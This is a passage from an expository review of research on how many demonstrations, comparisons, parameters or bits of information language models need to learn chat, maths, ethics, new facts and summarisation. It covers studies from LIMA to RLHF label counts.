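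The team then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and, separately, on 1,000 maths demonstrations. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the maths test and the maths-trained model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the judging instructions from the LIMA experiment, chose the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24% of the time. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx attribute this to a bias towards chatbot-style answers. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o chose the more accurate model's answers more often, by 57% to 20%, so such judges are not always wrong. But for maths, relying on GPT-4o's votes would make 1,000 general demonstrations seem like plenty, even though the test scores suggest they are far too few.

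Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx call the superficial alignment hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Their results count against the idea that a small dataset is enough for every target, but do not settle whether the maths demonstrations taught new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have since redefined superficiality in terms of program length.

### Chat, maths and code on the same models

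In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared how LLaMA models of different sizes learned chat, maths and coding. They trained the models on mostly machine-written demonstrations: 86,060 chatbot conversations, 110,142 solutions to about 7,500 maths problems, and 20,022 coding exercises. Programs checked the trained models' maths and code, and GPT-4 rated their chat replies out of ten.

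| Share of each dataset | Chat, 7B / 33B model | Maths, 7B / 33B model | Code, 7B / 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 4.00 / 2.30 | 12.7% / 29.2% | 5.5% / 14.0% |
| 1/64 | 5.11 / 5.99 | 22.7% / 44.6% | 9.1% / 18.6% |
| 1/16 | 5.61 / 6.17 | 35.9% / 54.6% | 12.2% / 22.0% |
| 1/4 | 5.85 / 6.66 | 43.4% / 56.1% | 11.6% / 25.6% |
| All | 5.88 / 6.63 | 49.1% / 57.9% | 18.4% / 26.8% |

Chat performance levelled off first. On the 33-billion-parameter model, 1,344 conversations (a 64th of the set) produced 85% of the improvement between the smallest dataset and the largest. In maths, a 64th of the set (1,720 solutions) produced 54% of the corresponding improvement. The chat result agrees with LIMA's figure of about a thousand examples, though a language model again judged the chat responses.

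Model size mattered as much as what was being taught. The larger model scored 44.6% on maths with 1,720 demonstrations, while the smaller one fell just short of that with 27,535. What the larger model had learned in pretraining cut the number of demonstrations it needed at least sixteenfold. Its maths score also nearly levelled off, rising only 3.3 points as the data grew from 6,883 solutions to 110,142. Many of the later solutions were new ways of solving the same problems, which may be why they added so little.

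### A few demonstrations before comparisons or rewards

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes selection as still the dominant account of fine-tuning and cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly shifts words that carry style. Two recent experiments on newer models that are still small by current standards show how little data a model needs to learn a format and how much that format affects later training.

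*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 to 20,000 labels each, in different mixtures of demonstrations and comparisons. Both the demonstrations and the comparisons came from people for some tasks and from language models for others. Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 labels, but mixtures made up mostly of comparisons did better with more. For summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 labels with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 labels with 75% demonstrations.

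Training on comparisons alone did little to improve maths scores. The base model often answered a problem with just a word or phrase, even when instructed to work in steps. The training method penalised departures from the base model's usual outputs, so step-by-step answers became common only slowly. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from a model trained on 10,000 comparisons and found some step-by-step reasoning, but not the exact layout they wanted. Replacing a tenth or less of the comparisons with demonstrations fixed the layout and improved maths scores by 15 to 20%. In a later summary, Raghavendra attributes the difference to the weaker signal in each comparison, and says comparisons are better used to improve accuracy after demonstrations have taught the style.

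In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used as few as eight demonstrations. They trained OLMo 2 1B, a base model with one billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, with a program rewarding correct answers. Without any demonstrations first, the trained model solved 35.0% of test problems within two attempts. It solved 69.3% when it was first trained on eight three-line addition examples, all with the wrong sum, and 60.7% when it was first trained on the full set of correct worked solutions.

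The eight examples with wrong sums showed the model where to put its reasoning and its answer, but they cannot have taught it arithmetic. The format mattered partly because the grader accepted only answers that followed a set marker. The remaining improvement came from reinforcement learning, which took far more feedback. It ran for 40,000 steps with eight attempts each, or about 320,000 automatic labels.

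The ranking of the different starts is less reliable than the benefit of having one. Eight examples with correct sums led to 60.9%, more than eight points below the result with wrong sums. Wrong sums are unlikely to make better training examples, so chance probably explains much of the spread. The benefit of a start was also smaller when the model had 32 tries per problem. The model with no demonstrations then solved 80.1%, and the various starts added less than ten points. It could often find the right answer, but not dependably, which fits the idea that demonstrations select an ability the model already has better than the idea that they teach a new one.

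### Creative writing and ethics

Few experiments of this kind include ethics. *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) covers ten abilities, including ethics. Human annotators checked every demonstration and wrote or revised some. The researchers fine-tuned Chinese-LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of each ability, with all ten mixed together. Scores for coding, biology and history kept rising. Creative writing improved with a little data and then levelled off. Scores for ethics and role-play barely changed, whatever the number of demonstrations or the size of the model.

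A further test with newer models gave a similar result for writing. Qwen1.5 7B scored 53 at continuing a novel after 2,000 demonstrations and 52 after 10,000, while a 14-billion-parameter version scored 62 after 2,000. In logical reasoning, by contrast, increasing the demonstrations from 2,000 to 4,000 raised the smaller model's score from 26 to 37.

Song and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be the wrong way to teach ethics and that human feedback might work better. That would greatly affect the cost of teaching moral judgement. But the ethics score could also have stayed flat because it began high, or because the test was too hard or too imprecise to detect an improvement.

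The scoring method makes a high starting score plausible. On open-ended questions, the model earned a point without writing anything if it assigned a higher probability to the human reference answer than to altered versions. One altered version changed a few details, and another ignored the question. In one role-play item, "Billie Holiday's jazz music" became "Justin Bieber's jazz music". A model can pass that item by knowing who sang jazz, which it would have learned in pretraining, so a thousand role-play demonstrations would hardly help. One ethics item asks how to respond to people who admire Western culture and find Chinese culture outdated, and the reference answer recommends an open mind and a balanced view. Even without any training in ethics, a pretrained model may well assign a higher probability to that answer than to a garbled alternative.

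Test difficulty is a less plausible explanation, because larger models usually do better on hard tests and the larger models here did not. Imprecise measurement could easily have hidden a modest gain, since each ability had 100 test questions and a score near 50% therefore has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

It is also possible that the demonstrations really did not help, because an answer about cultural pride may teach a model little about how to answer a question on medical confidentiality. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to judge moral answers that the models had written themselves. Choosing a sensible paragraph over a corrupted one is very different from deciding whether a nurse should keep a patient's secret, so the flat line is weak evidence about how many labels a model would need to learn to make that kind of decision.

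### New facts

Learning one fact rarely helps a model learn another. A demonstration of a polite reply teaches it something about every reply, but an example that names the most-streamed singer of 2023 teaches it nothing about who won an election that year. The number of demonstrations should therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of unrelated facts being taught.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* includes a small test of this, called Facts100. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and one that needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is. They fine-tuned the model on the direct questions and their answers, one demonstration per event, and used GPT-4o to grade the model's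 answers.

| Llama 3 8B | Direct questions, before / after | Two-step questions, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% / 65% | 12% / 37% |
| First trained on multi-step reasoning | 32% / 81% | 27% / 55% |

The base model failed about a third of the time even on questions it had seen in training. The copy in the second row had first been trained on 2,700 demonstrations of multi-step reasoning. These contained no recent news, so they could not have taught it the new facts, but they made it better at absorbing and using them. This copy did better still when the event was in the prompt, answering 71% of the two-step questions correctly.

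Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it worse at using old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested which questions about people, places and works PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could already answer, using Wikidata for the correct answers. They ran the model 170 times on each question and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

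The model learned the known examples much faster. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions had dropped. Across the runs, a simple formula accounted for most of the variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

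K and U are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the dataset is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and a model that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%.

Most of the damage was to facts the model had known. After training on unknown facts alone, it scored 37.5% overall at its peak and 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions the base model had always got right, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Learning unknown locations could make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues think it picks up a habit of giving answers that its own knowledge does not support. This is one reason developers try to train models to state only what they know. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) recounts a finding that once a model has learned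 a new fact, the name in the answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short factual answers, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

Their experiment also gives clear evidence that fine-tuning can affect what existing knowledge a model uses, as well as how it formats answers. The best training examples were facts that the base model knew unreliably, meaning that its most likely answer was right with some prompts and wrong with others. A model fine-tuned on these facts correctly answered 69.9% of test questions about other unreliably known facts, compared with 60.1% for a model fine-tuned on facts that the base model always got right. None of the tested facts appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge the model already had.

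## Counting the bits needed to adapt a model

Demonstrations, comparisons and prompts can all be measured in bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how long a program must be to make a given model reach a given score. The program can contain training examples, extra weights or only a prompt. If a short program is enough for a complex task, the model must already have contained most of the information the task requires.

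### The shortest program for a task

In their definition, a task consists of the possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the inputs. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define three quantities:

C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can read θ

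I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

C(T_δ) is the task's complexity, C(T_δ | θ) is its conditional complexity, and I is the information the model holds about the task. If a self-contained maths program needed a billion bits and one with access to the model's weights needed 5,000, the model would hold nearly all of the billion bits.

A program can ignore the weights, so access to them never makes the task more complex. A self-contained program could also include a compressed copy of the whole model, so *I* can't be much larger than that copy. Nobody can measure *I* within this range, because nobody knows how to find the shortest program that does maths without a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore restate the superficial alignment hypothesis using conditional complexity. In their version, many complex and useful tasks each have a short program that gets a high score when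 given access to the weights.

A task has no complexity until somebody fixes its scoring rule, so two standards for judging the nurse's dilemma would define two different tasks.

### Building short programs

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, but any program that reaches the target score gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. The researchers used three methods to build many Python programs, and kept those that no other program beat on both length and score. They counted the script and any stored data or weights toward a program's length, but not standard software libraries.

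One method stores training examples. The program fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. To save space, the method compresses the examples using the model's predictions, so a token that the model gives a probability of p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes few bits to store.

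Another method stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model. The most common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large matrix in the model. Each extra weight usually takes 16 bits, though one variant learns which weights it can store in fewer.

The simplest programs store a compressed prompt of a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and put it in front of every question.

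An upper bound can be very loose. An earlier method compressed the changes made by fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter, or three billion bits for a three-billion-parameter model. The maths dataset takes about 30 million bits, so a program that stores the data and repeats the training is a hundred times shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining stored examples with a few extra weights, but could not improve on their best programs. They leave open whether those programs are close to the shortest possible or whether the combination was a poor one.

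### Maths, translation and written instructions

The team tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on three tasks: grade-school maths (GSM8K), translation from English to French, and IFEval, a set of requests with rules such as "use only lowercase". Programs scored all the answers. For IFEval, a language model wrote the training examples, and a program kept only the answers that followed the rules.

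Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. Much of each program is code. The script needed to use a prompt takes 3,704 bits, so if both programs used prompts, as most of the shortest ones did, the compressed prompts took about 650 and 290 bits respectively.

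Higher scores took many more bits. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on maths with 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of one small photograph. The last six points took about 275 times as many bits as the entire shorter program, and even longer programs added little. The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed about five million bits to reach its best maths score of 67.6%, which the larger model had passed with less than a thousandth as many.

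Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this trade-off to answer Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, who had argued against the hypothesis because maths scores kept rising as demonstrations were added. Their reply is that a task can need little information to reach a high score but a great deal to reach the highest one. This reconciles the two sets of results, but the new definition does not fix how short a program or how high a score must be, so no measurement could clearly refute the hypothesis.

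Olmo 3 7B needed about 25 million bits to reach its best score of 68.5% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, five times as many as it needed for maths. This is the reverse of the order we would expect if style and format always took the fewest bits to teach. One likely reason is that IFEval tests whether a model can follow many different format rules on request, whereas the maths demonstrations in the earlier experiments taught a single fixed layout, which Llama 3 picked up from 100 examples. Pretraining text also contains plenty of arithmetic but few replies that follow a requested format rule, such as avoiding commas.

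The factor of five is rough, however. The longest programs were all adapters, and an adapter's size depends on how many weights the researchers gave it and how precisely they stored those weights. A score of 68% is also not equally hard to reach on maths and on format rules.

The team then compared models at different stages of training. No program they tried took Olmo 3 7B with random weights above 1.1% on maths, so pretraining made a good score reachable. Post-training raised the best scores further. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Post-training also meant that much shorter programs were enough to reach high scores. The pretrained SmolLM3 kept improving on maths until programs reached about 50 billion bits, while the post-trained models gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits.

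Vergara-Browne and colleagues caution that both models' post-training had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the drop, so they ran two other tasks to separate the effects. The lengths of the short programs also don't include post-training, which used about 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, because a program can use the already altered weights without getting longer.

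### How few parameters are enough

Researchers had earlier measured something similar on much smaller models. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) froze a model's D weights and trained only d numbers, with d far smaller than D:

θ = θ₀ + P(v)

Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights, v is the list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that spreads them across all the weights. Changing one number in v moves many weights at once, in a direction set by P. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that achieves 90% of the score from training every weight.

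RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed about 207 adjustable parameters to learn to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, and 774 to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 and 8,030. Across more than a dozen models, larger ones generally needed fewer. In a RoBERTa model pretrained from scratch and tested every 10,000 updates, the number fell steadily, though harder tasks needed more parameters throughout. Pretraining therefore made the model easier to adapt to tasks that were not in its pretraining data.

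People provided the yes-or-no labels for these tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues proved that the gap between the error rate on m training labels and on new cases is at most roughly proportional to the square root of d/m. For the same guarantee, BERT-Base would therefore need about ten times as many labels as RoBERTa-Large on the question task. The parameter count overstates the information learned. Stored at 32 bits each, 207 numbers take about 6,600 bits, but the paraphrase dataset has only about 3,700 labels, which carry at most one bit each. The 90% threshold is also lenient for a yes-or-no task, where guessing gets half the answers right.

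Newer experiments on language models give similar results. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning seems to need especially few parameters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains this by counting bits. In each episode, the model writes one answer and receives one right-or-wrong reward, which provides at most one bit, whereas a demonstration provides information with every token. In one of their experiments, about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each gave at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters, more than enough to store that information, and it performed as well as training the full model. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained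 on 5.3 million episodes, and so received at most 5.3 million bits.

*LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) puts the maximum information in 1,024 tokens of written feedback at about 17,600 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a score from one to ten. Real comments would convey far less, since most of their words are predictable or irrelevant.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer parameters. They gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct 13 adjustable numbers, shared across its layers through fixed random matrices, and trained them by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The numbers take up 26 bytes in total. The model reached 91%, compared with 83% when the same 13 numbers were trained on demonstrations. The researchers suggest that demonstrations work worse because the model must also learn details of wording that are irrelevant to getting the answer right.

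The gain on GSM8K from training 13 parameters is uncertain, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their main comparison and 88.2% in a table of several maths tests. The gain could therefore be 15 points or fewer than four. The harder tests in that table are stronger evidence of a gain. Training 13 parameters raised the average score over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

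The paper's preferred explanation is that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiments covered only maths, so they don't show that 26 bytes would also teach a model to write good fiction or weigh a moral dilemma.

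### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the number of training problems instead of the number of parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on a single maths problem, with a program marking each attempt. Its score on MATH500, a test of 500 harder problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

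One of the problems that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The base model could already do nearly all of it and answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. The official label, 12.8, is slightly wrong. Changing the label showed that little of the improvement depended on it.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for answering 12.8 (the official label) | 74.8% |
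| Reward for answering 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% |
| Reward for answering 4 (wrong) | 57.0% |
| Reward for a wrong number the model never guesses | 64.4% |
| No reward, only pressure to vary its output | 63.4% |

The last two rows involve no useful feedback about the answer, yet the score rises by more than 27 points. Most of this gain probably comes from format. The base model put its final answer in the required box only 60% of the time on this test, and often repeated itself until it ran out of space. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the grader could read, right or wrong, the model scored 65.4%. When they rewarded right answers in a matching run, it scored 72.8%. About four fifths of the improvement in the matching run therefore needed no information about which answers were correct.

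The remaining seven points are harder to explain by formatting, and Wang and colleagues take them as evidence of reasoning ability that the base model already had. The model improved in algebra, geometry and number theory, and a single problem can hardly have taught it those subjects. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, gained almost as much from a prompt as from reinforcement learning on the same problem. Its score rose from 51.0% to 75.4% when the sail problem and a model-written solution were placed before each question, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning.

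Llama 3.2 3B gained much less, rising from 40.8% to 45.8%, though training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%. The result therefore depends heavily on what the model had already learned. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that one well-chosen maths problem can also improve answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several subjects works better still.

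### Short programs can take many labels to find

"One example" here means one problem with one correct answer. The model attempted it 1,024 times at every training step, and the program marked each attempt. With the sail problem, the score was 69.8% after 60 steps (about 61,000 marked attempts) and reached 74.0% after 1,860 steps (about 1.9 million). Wang and colleagues note that their method doesn't save computation and may need more than ordinary training.

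The researchers had first trained the model on all 1,209 problems to rank them by how much its success rate varied. Picking one problem from 1,209 conveys at most about ten bits, but the ranking used many more marked attempts. Choosing by rank helped but wasn't essential, since 12 of the 14 problems they tried individually raised the score by at least 28 points.

The 13-parameter result also took far more feedback than the adapter's size suggests. Morris and colleagues used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so setting 208 bits took 90,000 automatic judgements. They also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each. If every run was the same length, the total for that adapter size was about 1.9 million judgements. A program can easily make that many. If people made them instead, even one run would need nearly three judgements for every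 prompt whose answers the InstructGPT contractors ranked.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise measure only the finished program, not the procedure that found it. The program's length includes the adapter and the script, but not the full datasets the adapters learned from, which for maths meant 395,000 examples. The search uses up labels because many of them repeat what earlier labels established, or mark attempts that were almost certain to succeed or fail.

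Even choosing between finished models uses labels. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that picking one of N trained runs adds at most log₂ N bits of information from the grader to the result, provided the runs were trained without the grader's verdicts. Picking the best of eight therefore adds at most three bits, even if the best run scores far above the rest. A developer who compares the eight runs on 1,000 problems uses 8,000 graded answers to add at most three bits.

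Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model absorbs from its labels in a way that separates it from the number of labels. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits its current predictions would need to encode the correct label. They add up these costs over all n examples, then subtract what n new labels would cost after training:

excess description length = (total cost of the training labels) − n × (average cost of a new label)

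Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. It assigns each answer a probability of 50% for the first 100, then learns the rule and assigns the right label a probability of 90% from then on. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode, and the other 900 take about 137. A thousand new labels would take about 152, so the model has absorbed about 85 bits from the training labels. If the labels were random, new ones would take as many bits as the training labels did, and the difference would be close to zero however many labels the developer collected.

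*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models. It finds that when training draws out an ability the model already has, a few bits, in many cases from a single example, can be enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. It also finds that teaching a new ability produces a different pattern as the amount of data grows.

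## Human comparisons in published projects and reward models

Programs supplied most of the labels in the experiments that counted bits. When people supply them, each label takes time or money, so research teams tend to report how many they used. The reported numbers range from 700 comparisons for a simulated robot to 15 million pairs of forum answers. These numbers may not reflect how complex each target is.

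Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Two years later the method reached language models, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to train GPT-2 on story-writing and summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summaries with larger models and closer supervision of the raters. InstructGPT followed in 2022. So did an Anthropic chatbot that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained on two separate sets of comparisons, whose sizes *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives. For the largest dataset,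 Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange instead of hired raters. (They are not the team that trained a model on one maths problem.)

| Project | What people judged | Labels | Form of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robot doing backflips | 900 | Better of two clips |
| | Standard simulated-robot tasks | 700 per task | Better of two clips |
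| | Atari games | 5,500 per game | Better of two clips |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Cheerful or descriptive story continuations | 5,000 to 20,000 per style | Best of four |
| | Summaries of Reddit posts or news | 15,000 to 60,000 per source | Best of four |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 | Better of two |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to customers' requests | 33,000 prompts | Ranking of four to nine |
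| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness | 44,000 | More helpful of two |
| | Harmlessness | 42,000 | More harmful of two |
| Wang and colleagues | Answers on Stack Exchange | 15 million | Higher-voted of two |

These are the numbers of labels that teams collected, which may be fewer than they needed or far more. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness datasets being almost the same size therefore doesn't show that the two are equally complex. Finding how many labels are needed to reach a target level of performance requires training on smaller amounts as well, which few projects have done with human labels.

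Even the totals are uncertain. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons in their paper, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), which reanalyses their full public release, counts 92,842 in the training part and 84,625 in the validation part. Ziegler and colleagues' figures include labels collected for evaluation and repeat labels for measuring agreement, but exclude quality-control questions and the work of raters whose labels the team discarded. Ziegler and colleagues warn that for a short training run, this extra work can easily exceed the labels needed for training.

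The time each label takes also varies. Christiano and colleagues' contractors typically spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips, so 5,500 labels took about five hours. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of hours.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues compared 900 pairs of clips in under an hour, and from these comparisons a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The networks had no pretraining, so the comparisons cannot have selected a skill that was already there.

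The labels trained a reward model, and the robot learned how to move its joints by practising against that model in simulation. The labels therefore had to convey only what a good backflip looks like, which probably takes far less information than how to perform one. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the robots and game-playing agents did. For the eight standard robot tasks, the official reward is a simple formula based on distances, positions and speeds. Training with 700 human labels per task nearly matched training on that formula.

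A model can therefore learn a new skill with few human labels, provided that practice takes few resources and the reward is simple. This makes it harder to infer from a small number of labels that training only selected among behaviours the model could already produce, because language models also practise against a reward model during reinforcement learning.

Atari games needed more labels, and their results varied more. When a program labelled the clips by the game's score, 3,300 labels were enough to match or nearly match ordinary training on Pong and BeamRider, but the method never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human labels often worked about as well as a set of machine labels 40% smaller. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds are confusing to judge. On Enduro, a racing game, human labels worked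 better than the game's score. The agent seldom overtook a car by chance, so it seldom scored, but the raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

### Style and summaries in the same study

Ziegler and colleagues came closest to comparing a simple target with a complex one using the same method. They used the same 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model throughout and hired raters to choose the best of four outputs. For style, the model continued a book excerpt by about 24 tokens, and raters picked either the most "positive and happy" continuation or the most vividly descriptive. For content, the model summarised a Reddit post or a news article in up to 75 tokens.

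GPT-2 needed few labels to learn a style. Raters preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 labels to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Quadrupling the labels made almost no difference. Raters preferred the 20,000-label model to the 5,000-label one only 52% of the time for cheerfulness and 53% for descriptiveness. Ziegler and colleagues consider even 2,500 labels enough for cheerfulness. They point to earlier evidence that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples, which suggests that GPT-2 already represented the difference between cheerful and gloomy text.

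For summaries, the effect of extra labels is much harder to make out.

| How often raters preferred the 60,000-label model | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| To the 15,000-label model | 79% | 47% |
| To the 30,000-label model | 40% | 62% |
| To summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| To the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization models on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 human labels. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label model did much better than the 15,000-label model, but the 30,000-label model did better still. On news, the 60,000-label model beat the 30,000-label model but did slightly worse than the 15,000-label one. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that noise explains some of this pattern, but repeating such runs with human labels is expensive. They also report significant returns up to 60,000 labels on ROUGE, an automatic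 measure of overlap with human-written summaries. Their average scores support this for Reddit, rising from 10.1 to 11.0 to 11.2 as the number of labels grew. For news, the 15,000-label model had the highest average of the three, at 29.6.

The last two rows of the table show that the labels taught the model to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Copying kept its summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before training. They had not intended to teach copying, but the raters preferred the model's summaries to ones people had written. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Raters could also check copied sentences faster than paraphrases. More labels from the same raters would presumably have reinforced the copying.

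Disagreement between raters is unlikely to explain why style took fewer labels, because raters agreed less about style. When choosing among four options, two raters agreed 38% of the time for cheerfulness and 46% for Reddit summaries, compared with 25% by chance. Even so, 5,000 style labels were enough. This is some of the better evidence that the number of human labels needed depends on what is being taught, though it comes from two styles, two kinds of summary and a model far weaker than current ones.

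The amount of feedback needed also depends on how well the model must perform. In a separate test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the raters with a program that scored how positive a text was, and trained a smaller GPT-2 on the program's choices. The model needed 20,000 to 60,000 labels to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's scores. The target was again a cheerful tone, but the model now had to come close to the best achievable score, not just please raters more than an untrained model did.

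Stiennon and colleagues then used about the same number of labels on the same Reddit task and got much better summaries. Their largest trained summariser had 6.7 billion parameters. They trained the raters carefully, answered their questions and collected labels in large batches, which made quality easier to check. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. After the researchers adjusted for length, raters preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. The figure for the earlier copying model was 96%, but its raters used an easier standard, so the higher figure doesn't show that it summarised better.

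### How far one set of comparisons reaches

A set of comparisons covers a tiny share of what users might ask, so its value depends on how well a model trained on it generalizes to other cases. Stiennon and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on Reddit posts on news summaries. Its choices matched the raters' 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which raters agreed with each other. The summarization model trained with this reward model also wrote news summaries almost as good as those of a model fine-tuned on news.

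InstructGPT also generalized to tasks that were rare in its training data. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could answer questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had just learned the tastes of particular contractors. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the training groups' choices 72.4% of the time and the fifth group's 69.6% of the time.

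A few tens of thousands of mostly English prompts probably could not have taught a model to follow instructions in other languages from scratch. The model must have learned those languages in pretraining. The feedback seems to have taught it something general about following instructions, which it could apply wherever it had the underlying ability.

Large numbers of less relevant examples did worse than a smaller number of relevant ones. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. Both models did slightly worse than one fine-tuned on the contractors' 13,000 or so demonstrations alone. The public collections were mostly tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, whereas most customers wanted open-ended writing or brainstorming.

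Comparisons for one target can also teach the opposite of another. Bai and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose the more helpful of two replies in ordinary conversations. In a separate task, crowd workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. A reward model trained mainly on either set did much worse than chance on the other. If someone asks how to rob a bank, for example, the reply with the most practical detail is both more helpful and more harmful. Extra helpfulness labels would only have strengthened the model's preference for harmful replies. Training on a mixture of both sets solved most of the problem, and larger models were much less sensitive to the proportions.

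Bai and colleagues let the crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. They did not focus on honesty, because they expected methods other than pure human feedback to teach it more efficiently.

### Returns from more comparisons

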